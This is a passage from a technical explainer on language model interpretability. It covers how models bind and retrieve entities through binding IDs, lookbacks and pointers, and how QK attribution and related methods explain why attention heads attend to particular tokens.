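No one can observe the tags on their own, but averaging can isolate the difference between two of them. Over 500 texts, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second. Which countries appear is random, so the content averages out and the difference between the tags remains. Adding this vector to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's exchanges the tags while leaving the countries where they are. They did the same for the names, and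 scored LLaMA 30B against the original text after correcting for its general preference for some answers:

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for the first name | Accuracy for the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

If the model were choosing at random between the two possible answers, its accuracy would be about 0.5. An accuracy near zero means that it consistently gave the other person's city. The fourth row is the strongest evidence that the changes don't merely damage the activations, because two changes that each reverse the answer cancel when combined.

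The tags also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three pairs. Tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Tags from a version that lists all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, so the tags don't depend on the two words sharing a clause. Tags from texts about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from texts about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Random vectors gave 0.31, about the same as guessing. Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, exchanging tags worked better in larger models.

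Models don't use binding IDs for every task. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B film reviews to classify, with the options listed first, either as *C: Negative* and *A: Positive* or with the letters swapped. They copied the activations at the end of each option (for *Negative*, the token *ative* and the space after it) from one version into the other. This almost completely changed which letter the model chose. If the model were using binding IDs, those positions would hold only the option and its binding ID, which are the same in both versions. The positions must instead hold information about the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

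They also tested whether a tag is just the item's location. LLaMA applies position inside each attention layer instead of storing it in the residual stream, so one can change the position an activation appears to have. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names hardly changed the answers, and swapping those of the countries changed them only slightly. The model therefore does not find the answer by its distance from the question. The tag could still encode the item's order, because if an early layer had already written "second" into the residual stream at *Thailand*, changing the activation's apparent position afterwards would not erase it.

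### Addresses, pointers and payloads

Binding IDs describe how a model stores a pair. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how it gets the answer back out. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container, as in this simplified version:

*Bob pours beer into a bottle, and afterwards Carla pours coffee into a cup.*

The question is about what one of two characters believes a container holds. If neither can see the other, the answer to a question about the other's container is *unknown*.

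Prakash and colleagues found a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of information, the source reference, to two places. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream at the same position as the payload, the item that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position where the model needs the payload. There the pointer forms a head's query, and the address forms the matching key. The head attends to the address, and its OV circuit brings the payload forward.

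The references in these stories are ordering IDs, a term they take from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui. An ordering ID records whether a character, container or drink was the first or second of its kind. Answering a question takes two lookbacks:

1. **Binding lookback.** The position of each drink holds the ordering IDs of its character and container as an address. The question supplies pointers to the same two IDs. Where they match, the model retrieves the drink's own ordering ID, such as "second drink".
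2. **Answer lookback.** That ordering ID now serves as the pointer. It matches the position of the second drink, and the model retrieves the word *coffee*.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is useful because a model reads the story before the question. The model can store addresses with items that may matter, since it can't prepare an answer to every possible question.

### Separating the pointer from the answer

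To test the answer lookback, the team used activation patching on Llama-3-70B, with 80 pairs of stories. In the original story, the question is about Carla's cup and the answer is *coffee*, the second drink. In the other story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer is *tea*, the first drink. The team copied the activation at the final colon, where the model is about to answer, from the other story into the original, one layer at a time.

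The model should output *tea* if the patched activation held the answer itself, *coffee* as before if it held nothing relevant, and *beer* if it held a pointer to the first drink, because the model would follow that pointer in the original story. *Beer* is not the correct answer to either prompt. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave *beer*. Patching after layer 56 gave *tea* in all 80 cases.

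So the model first holds a pointer to the word at the final position, then replaces it with the word itself between layers 52 and 56. If both stories had used the same drinks, the experiment could not have shown this, because transferring the pointer and transferring the word might have produced the same answer. The pointer must also be based on order, since it leads to *beer*. Both questions concern Carla's cup, so a pointer to "the drink in Carla's cup" would have led back to *coffee*.

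The team tested the binding lookback in a similar way. They swapped the activations at the characters and containers between stories told in different orders, while holding the activations at the drinks fixed. In layers 20 to 34, this made the model choose the other drink. The swap had little effect when the activations at the drinks were not held fixed. The account predicts this, because changing the source reference changes the address and the pointer together, so they still match.

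A third lookback also depended on a match. When the story states whether one character can observe the other, the model seems to give that sentence its own reference. The team copied activations from a story in which the character can see the other. Copying the sentence's activations alone changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the later tokens alone changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both were copied, presumably because the pointer and address then came from the same story. The team did not establish what this lookback retrieves, though their evidence suggests it is the ordering ID of the character being observed.

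A lookback resembles induction in that both match a query against information that an earlier head has moved. In the induction example *Ms Okafor … Ms*, the model has to copy the identity of *Ms* only once, to *Okafor*, because the second *Ms* is the same token and can form the query from its own embedding. In a lookback, the colon at the end of a question holds no information about Carla until the model copies a reference there. Since the query comes from that copied reference, a lookback can connect two positions that have no words in common.

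The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B used nearly the same layers, with the pointer present from layer 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. However, the directions that encoded the pointer differed between the two sets of stories, so a direction found in one may not work in the other. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise reports that a model rereads a binding from its source when a question requires it. In its test, two objects each have one colour in reality and another in a painting. The binding remains readable throughout, but affects the output only locally.

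### Three ways to point at an item

Almost all of this evidence comes from texts with two or three groups, where "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether a model can still rely on order in a list of 20. They considered three kinds of pointer and designed pairs of prompts in which each would lead to a different answer. In a version with four pairs, the original text is:

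*Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?*

The other text rearranges the pairs:

*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

The original answer is *tea* and the other answer is *pie*. Now copy the activation at the last position from the second run into the first, at a layer where it holds a pointer and not yet the answer:

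| Mechanism | What the copied pointer refers to | Where it leads in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | *jam* |
| Lexical | The pair that contains *Ann* | *ale* |
| Reflexive | The item *pie* | *pie* |

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains *tea*.

Prakash and colleagues found the positional mechanism. The lexical mechanism is the most obvious, since it uses the word in the question to find the word bound to it. The reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer to the answer itself, seems roundabout, but word order makes it necessary. When the question is *Who loves pie?*, the answer, *Ann*, comes before *pie* in the context, so her position can't hold *pie* as an address. A model can instead copy a reference to *Ann* forward to the first *pie*. The *pie* in the question retrieves this reference and passes it to the last position, where a head follows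 it back to *Ann*.

Experiments that block attention support this route. On a task about objects in boxes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the question word in Gemma-2-2B from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. When the answer came before the question word in the listed pair, this block in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after it, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the question word could not attend to any listed item in any layer. The model can therefore form a lexical pointer from the question word alone, but it has to use attention to retrieve a reflexive pointer from the earlier text.

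The patch in the *pie* experiment might have carried the word itself instead of a pointer to it, since *pie* is the correct answer to the second question. To test this, the team changed the second text so that Ann loved *cod*, which appears nowhere in the original. A copied word would make the model answer *cod*, but a pointer to *cod* would have no match in the original text. Patching at the layer used in the main experiments did not make the model answer *cod*. Patching one layer later did, so the model can answer with a word missing from the text. The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer. When such a pointer fails, the model falls back on position.

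### Why position fails in the middle of a list

With 20 groups, position almost completely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when the pointer referred to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the correct one, as if the pointer gave only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence for these middle groups. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when the answer came last.

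The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten tasks for the two models tested on them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reproduced the positional result in Gemma-2-2B, where order explained the answers well at the ends of the list and poorly in the middle. Texts with more groups are also longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter ones to the length of the 20-group texts. The results were close to those without padding, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

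They then combined the mechanisms in one formula. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to. The predicted logit for the item in group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\} .$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, which gives nearby groups part of the score. The other two terms each raise a single group, because $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width of the curve depends on where in the list the pointer refers:

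$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma ,$$

where *n* is the number of groups. The team ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the weights and the three width parameters to 70% of the combinations.

They scored the predictions by 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that they are identical. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on sentences about musicians, by where the answer falls in its group of three:

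| Prediction | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
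| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scores 0.95, exact position alone 0.44, and a uniform guess 0.50. Exact position does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, so it gets no credit when the model favours a neighbouring group.

This makes the contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 look more decisive than it is. Position alone reaches an average of 0.76 if it can be imprecise, and exact position with the other two mechanisms gives 0.85. Either change closes most of the gap, so the two scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra mechanisms. The evidence for those mechanisms is the drop in score when one is missing, such as from 0.95 to 0.69 without the reflexive term.

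The formula also predicts only averages over 150 interventions, and individual answers may vary more. It adds the three terms as if they were independent, although the team saw them interact. The lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed close to the positional one, and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

### Adding filler text

Most documents are not uninterrupted lists, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted remarks such as *this is a known fact* between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. Gemma-2-2B's mix of mechanisms in the box task stayed much the same until the text was about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on positional information, although that information became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list,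 except for the first group.

The team suggests that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than information near its ends. That is plausible, but the test used filler that mentions nothing a model would need to track. Ordinary documents keep introducing people and objects, and in the team's own padding experiment, the number of items to bind mattered more than length. Real text might therefore weaken positional pointers much sooner.

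### How the architecture changes the mix

All nine of those models encode position in the same general way, by rotating queries and keys in every attention layer. Many newer models vary the encoding from layer to layer. Some rotate only in layers that attend to a short window of nearby text, and use no position encoding in layers that attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the patching test on 22 models, 13 of the uniform type and 9 of the mixed type. With *P*, *L* and *R* for the number of answers that followed the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers, they calculated

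$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R} .$$

Every uniform model had a ratio of at least 0.59, and every mixed model had one of at most 0.53. The ratios ranged from 0.28 for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 1.85 for Qwen2.5-72B. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that uniform models rely primarily on position. For some of these models, position accounts for only a plurality of the classified answers, since a ratio of 0.59 corresponds to 37%.

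The 22 models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of position encoding. To isolate it, Enouen and Galhotra compared three models of 665 million parameters with the same training settings. The ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.40 with short-window layers added and rotation kept in every layer. Removing rotation from the whole-text layers as well lowered it to 0.14.

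Ordering IDs may be the reason. A linear classifier could read an item's place in a list of 20 with 94.8% accuracy from the uniform model's activations, but with only 82.7% from the mixed model's. It read the object paired with the item about equally well from both, at 99.0% and 99.4%. A layer that attends only to nearby tokens can't easily count through a long list, and a layer that attends to the whole list has no explicit position information. Enouen and Galhotra present this explanation as a hypothesis, though, and as in the counting study, the model may not use the information a classifier can read.

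The two models also fail on different tasks. In one test, the text contained four keys, each made of four hyphenated words, and the model had to return the value for one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the uniform model scored 97.0% and the mixed model 88.2%. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. But when the model had to return every value stored under a key, the mixed model scored 80.8% and the uniform model 35.0%. Matching by content would produce the mixed model's results, since it finds everything relevant but confuses similar items. No one has yet changed the mechanism inside one of these models to see whether its scores change accordingly.

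### How training data produces abstract references

Training data can also shift the balance between looking up items by position and by content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied Gur-Arieh's intervention to lists of up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while a model also trained on images mainly matched by content. The paper argues that content matching should extend better to long lists because it doesn't require the model to count further than it did in training.

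*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examined the role of data more directly by training small networks from scratch. The main task had two rules: in an ABA example, such as *cat dog cat*, the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB example, such as *cat dog dog*, it repeats the second. After one example, the network sees two new tokens and has to complete them by the same rule. If the new tokens are *red blue*, the answer is *red* after *cat dog cat* and *blue* after *cat dog dog*.

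A transformer the size of GPT-2 small learned to solve this with symbol abstraction heads, which Yang and colleagues had earlier found in large language models. These heads turn a token into an abstract role, A or B, based on which other token it matches. Li and Webb found three of them in an early layer. At the third token of the example, each head attended to the identical earlier token. To check that the heads' output represents the role and not the word, Li and Webb patched it between examples such as *cat dog dog* and *dog cat dog*, which end in the same word but follow different rules. This still shifted the answer towards the other rule.

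To compare networks, they averaged the activation at the third token over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. They then subtracted one average and added the other while the network processed new tokens. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high rate means that the network encodes the role in the same way for different words, and uses it. More varied training data raised the rate in all four comparisons:

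| What varied in training | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | Near 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens restricted to one role | Near 0% if all were | 98% if none were |

Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. Networks trained on 200 examples never learned to solve new cases, so their low flip rate is weak evidence of which solution variety favours. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, whereas the two rules had three tokens, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules. The last comparison is easier to interpret because the networks solved ordinary test cases almost perfectly at every level of restriction. When every token had only one role in training, the network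 could learn each token's role separately. Networks trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, but those with larger vocabularies passed.

Li and Webb found the same tendency in a small version of the binding problem. Given *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob*, the network has to answer *tall*. They swapped the average activations for "first pair" and "second pair" at the final name, much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags. This switched the answer in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens, and in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. Restricting every token to one role reduced the rate from 100% to 44%.

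They conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. The strongest evidence comes from a plain MLP with no attention, which receives all the tokens as a single long vector. It reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks, although on the rule task it needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Transformers with altered attention also reached 90–100%.

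However, the flip rate shows only that the MLP has a reusable internal variable for the rule or the pair. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP computes or applies it. An MLP of this kind can't perform a lookback in the sense above, since it has no attention heads to join a pointer to an address. Model size also made a difference. With a vocabulary of 50, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, while the 12-layer one had 0% when it did and developed the abstract solution only with much more training. Together with Enouen and Galhotra's results, this suggests that many architectures can learn abstract references, though the architecture affects how soon they appear and which kind a model tends to use.

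The small transformers also differed from large language models in how they applied the rule. In large models, Yang and colleagues found two further types of head: symbolic induction heads, which predict the next role, and retrieval heads, which turn that role back into a word. (Here "retrieval head" is defined by this conversion, not by a score on the needle test.) Li and Webb's transformers had neither. They copied both new tokens to the final position, in separate subspaces for A and B, and then appeared to rotate these subspaces so that the right token was where the output layer reads. Up to layer 4, a linear classifier trained on one rule could identify the A token under the other rule every time. From layer 7 onwards, it identified the correct answer instead. These measurements fit a rotation, but Li and Webb did not test it with an intervention.

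With only two candidates, a network can bring both forward and choose between them. Doing this for a list of 20 would require 20 subspaces, one for each item, whereas a pointer lets the model leave the items in place and fetch one. Li and Webb suspect that small networks would develop the missing heads if the rules were more varied and it were less certain which one applied, but they have not yet tested this.

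## Why a head attends to one token rather than another

In a lookback, a head attends to the right drink because a pointer in its query matches an address in a key. Prakash and colleagues could show this because they already had a hypothesis about what the query and key held, and wrote pairs of stories to test it. Often, researchers know that a head attended to a certain token and that this changed the prediction, but not what in the query and key produced the high score.

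### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which map the computation behind one prediction on one prompt. They replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, so that most nodes in the graph are features. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the output logits, and the errors that the transcoders leave. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

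$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route between the two through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits.

The method requires constant attention weights, so the team freezes them at the values the model computed on that prompt. As a result, the graph shows what the heads moved between positions, but not why they attended to those positions. Hanna and Ameisen froze attention the same way in their 2026 study of the phrase *an accountant*.

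On some prompts, the omitted step is the one that matters, and Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* with *Sally*. The graph links "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the *Sally* logit, so it shows only that the model predicted *Sally* because the name appeared earlier. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer *B* to a feature for tokens that follow *(b)*, but omits how the model chose that option over the other two.

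### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues supply the missing step with a calculation called QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. The state at any position is then a sum of feature directions *f*, each multiplied by its activation *z*, plus a remainder *r*, which holds a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For a query position *i* and a key position *j*,

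$$x_i = \sum_m z_m f_m + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n z'_n f_n + r_j .$$

Substituting both sums into the head's score, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} z_m\, z'_n\, G_{mn} + (\text{terms with } r_i \text{ or } r_j), \qquad G_{mn} = f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n .$$

Each term in the sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. The features' activations depend on the prompt, but the interaction strength $G_{mn}$ depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions.

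Suppose two features are active at the query, with activations of 2 and 1, and two at the key, with activations of 1 and 3, and that *G* is diagonal with entries 1.5 and 0.5. The first pair contributes 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 and the second contributes 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the score is 4.5. A competing position that has only the second key feature, also with an activation of 3, scores 1.5 and gets about a twentieth of the attention that the first position gets. Without the first query feature, both positions would score 1.5 and get equal attention. The head therefore prefers the first position because of the first pair, even though the second key feature is the most active of the four.

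Real prompts have far more terms. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of features for one head and one pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort these by size and examine the largest, which is feasible if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives some support for that. It calculates the interaction strength of every pair of features in advance and finds the interactions quite sparse, with one pair much stronger than any other.

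### Head loadings

A model has hundreds of heads, and several may attend to *Sally* for reasons unrelated to the prediction. To decide which ones to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each graph edge passes through each head. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* one layer later, the loading of head *h* is

$$L_h = z_s\, z_t \left(f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s\right) a^h_{ts},$$

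where $a^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The loading is large only if the head attends to the source and its OV circuit also turns the source feature into the target feature. A head that attends to *Sally* but writes something unrelated gets a loading near zero.

The formula applies only to features in adjacent layers. Across several layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has 12 heads, and information can also stay in the residual stream, there are 13 routes through one layer and 371,293 through five. The team therefore trained autoencoders at every layer instead of using transcoders, whose features can be many layers apart. But effects that pass through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model correctly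 only on the prompt being studied.

### What the heads matched in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The heads with high loadings in the *Aunt Sally* prompt combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Both are broader than literal induction, which would match *Aunt* in the query with "the previous token was *Aunt*" in the key. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation in the steering experiment in which other heads seemed to compensate. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at *Sally*, but only inside the chosen heads' QK circuits, so the OV circuits could still copy *Sally* if the heads attended to it. The model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted common names for an aunt instead.

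An earlier group of heads had carried information from the first *Aunt* to *Sally*, turning an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was *Aunt*" feature. These heads serve the same function as the previous-token head in ordinary induction, but their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. The key features respond to words such as *Mr.* and *Aunt*. In a text with several titled names, this match would not pick out the right title, so position must also contribute.

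*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used another method and found a similarly broad match in head 5.5, an induction head from the indirect object circuit. The head's attention from the second *John* to *went*, the word after the first *John*, depends strongly on a "names" component in the query and a "token followed a name" component in the key. Ablating these components suppressed the attention. But the word after *Mary* also follows a name, so the two components alone can't explain why the head attends to *went* rather than to that word.

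In an example with a longer name, two matches operate in parallel. Haiku completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary* with *Sue*. In the relevant heads, "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after *Mary*" features in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query interact with the same kind of features in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little to the attention score.

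Weak cross terms imply that the two matches are independent. If the head had only one matching rule, each feature would have a single strength, and $G_{mn}$ would be the query feature's strength times the key feature's strength. For a two-by-two matrix, the product of the diagonal entries would then equal the product of the cross terms. With 1.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal, the cross terms would have to multiply to 0.75, so neither could be zero. In Kamath and colleagues' terms, the matrix has a rank of at least 2. They add that even two matches are a great simplification. For example, the constant bias in the query also interacts with general name features, which makes these heads attend more to names whatever the current token is.

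The method also applies when the answer is a word that isn't in the context. Given the French for *The opposite of "small" is*, Haiku outputs *grand*, and a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" features. Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made *grand* much less likely, and the model began to output near-synonyms of *petit*, such as *peu* and *faible*. Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These heads therefore write a different meaning from that of the word they attend to.

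### Choosing and checking an answer

In the World War II question, the heads that selected *B* responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score came from the query's constant bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers regardless of the query's features. The rest came from query features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two further experiments, they also strengthened those features on option A or option C. The model's answer changed in line with the proposed mechanism. The same head has a wider role on ordinary text, so "choosing the correct option" describes what it does here but not necessarily its general function.

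The interventions explain how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it came to mark 1945. The graph suggests that the model marks 1945 by combining features for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers *Yes*, and if *red* replaces *yellow*, it answers *No*. Kamath and colleagues found that in both versions, the features that led to the answer received input from broadly similar features at *banana*, but through different heads. "Concordance heads" carried the information when the stated colour was right, and "discordance heads" carried it when the colour was wrong. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and compares this with the stated colour, as one would expect.

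Concordance heads and discordance heads both compare the colour in the query with *banana* in the key, but with opposite signs. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and "red" and "banana" does the reverse. A graph with frozen attention and no head loadings would show similar inputs leading to opposite answers.

To test the account, the team kept the word *yellow* in the prompt but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to *banana*, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to *No*. Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also reverse an answer. Turning *No* into *Yes* through concordance heads took more steering than turning *Yes* into *No* through discordance heads. The team suggests, but didn't test,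 that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads respond to arithmetic. When Haiku checks whether 18 + 5 = 23, they attend from *23* to the second number, and their scores depend on a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of five. This feature raises the concordance heads' scores when the second number is *5* and the discordance heads' scores when it is *6*. Again the team found no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because an earlier calculation could lie in the part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct. Some of the positive evidence doesn't depend on the features. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, as expected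 if concordance heads give similar queries and keys high scores and discordance heads give them low ones.

### Loose matching and literal copying

Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head can match flexibly and still copy exactly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does this in rhyming verse. At the word *gleam*, the head attends to the line break after *dream*, although *gleam* hasn't occurred before. The strongest feature pair consists of a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then converts "the current token is a line break" into "predict a line break", as in any induction head.

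The head here predicts the end of the line, not the rhyming word, which is already in the text. Luger and colleagues infer the mechanism from attributions for this one pair of tokens, so it has less support than those they tested by steering. They also report heads that match opposites, words across languages, corresponding places in two lists, and *aunt* with *uncle*. Matching tends to be literal in early layers and looser in middle layers, so a score that counts only repeated tokens misses many of the middle-layer heads.

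Another of their heads attends to things that don't belong. The team wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights produce this preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities in other countries.

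In one natural text, this head attended from *Ivory*, in *Ivory Coast*, to the word *a* in *we've had a real laugh*. The tokens themselves don't explain this, but QK attribution showed that a Zambian feature was active at *a*. An earlier head had written the feature there after attending from *a* to *chikumbuso*, the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the team replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, attention to *a* fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits a preference for mismatches. But when they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so mismatch alone doesn't explain the 0.87 in the original text.

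### What the score leaves unexplained

QK attribution explains a score, but attention depends on how that score compares with those at all other positions. The score of 4.5 that wins in the worked example would get only about 5% of the attention against a competitor that scored 7.5. A feature pair that adds the same amount to the score at every position has no effect on attention, however large that amount is. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but have to look for important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal such a rule.

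The calculation also ignores position. In models that rotate their queries and keys according to position, the same two features can raise the attention score when the tokens are one position apart and lower it when they are fifty apart.

Reconstruction errors also multiply, because the terms with $r_i$ combine the query's unexplained part with everything in the key, and the terms with $r_j$ combine the key's unexplained part with everything in the query. A large error at one position can therefore make much of a score uninterpretable, even if the features at the other position are clear. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues' earlier method, a prompt had deliberately scrambled spelling and capitals, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes.

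One response is to also replace the attention layers with trained units that are easier to interpret. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this type that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for Qwen3-1.7B. Other researchers have looked for methods that don't need trained features.

### Subspaces of the QK circuit

If one already knows which property might drive a head, the queries and keys themselves can show where the head represents it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* collects queries *q* together with two sets of keys, some that match the query in the chosen property ($k^+$) and some that don't ($k^-$). It then calculates

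$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\, {k^+}^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\, {k^-}^\top\right].$$

If the two sets are alike in every other respect, the other interactions cancel, and the strongest directions of $\Delta C$ show where the query and the key represent the property. In an artificial task with known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions to represent every property separately. When it had too few, the properties shared dimensions and the method could not separate them.

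In Llama 3.1 8B, the method gives further evidence for two of the three pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed. The texts had nine objects in nine boxes. In heads that attended to the right box, order took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping the keys' coordinates in one of these subspaces moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping them in both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

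One can then split each score into a part from order, a part from the object's identity, and a remainder. The remainder shows how much of the score the two pointers don't explain. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property one removes first. The method also can't detect a property that nobody tests for.

Singular value decomposition avoids this choice, because it splits the QK circuit into pairs of directions using the weights alone:

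$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j) .$$

Each query direction $u_k$ interacts with only one key direction $v_k$. GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs per head, compared with thousands of feature pairs. Singular directions must be perpendicular, but a model's features need not be, so a direction may not correspond to a single property.

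*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced the signals that heads exchange in the indirect object task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a method called ACC++. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. The method estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight, removes the most influential one, recalculates the weight, and repeats these steps until the weight falls below a threshold. It accounts for competing positions because it uses the weight after the softmax. It also handles rotated queries and keys by first applying the rotation to the residual stream vectors.

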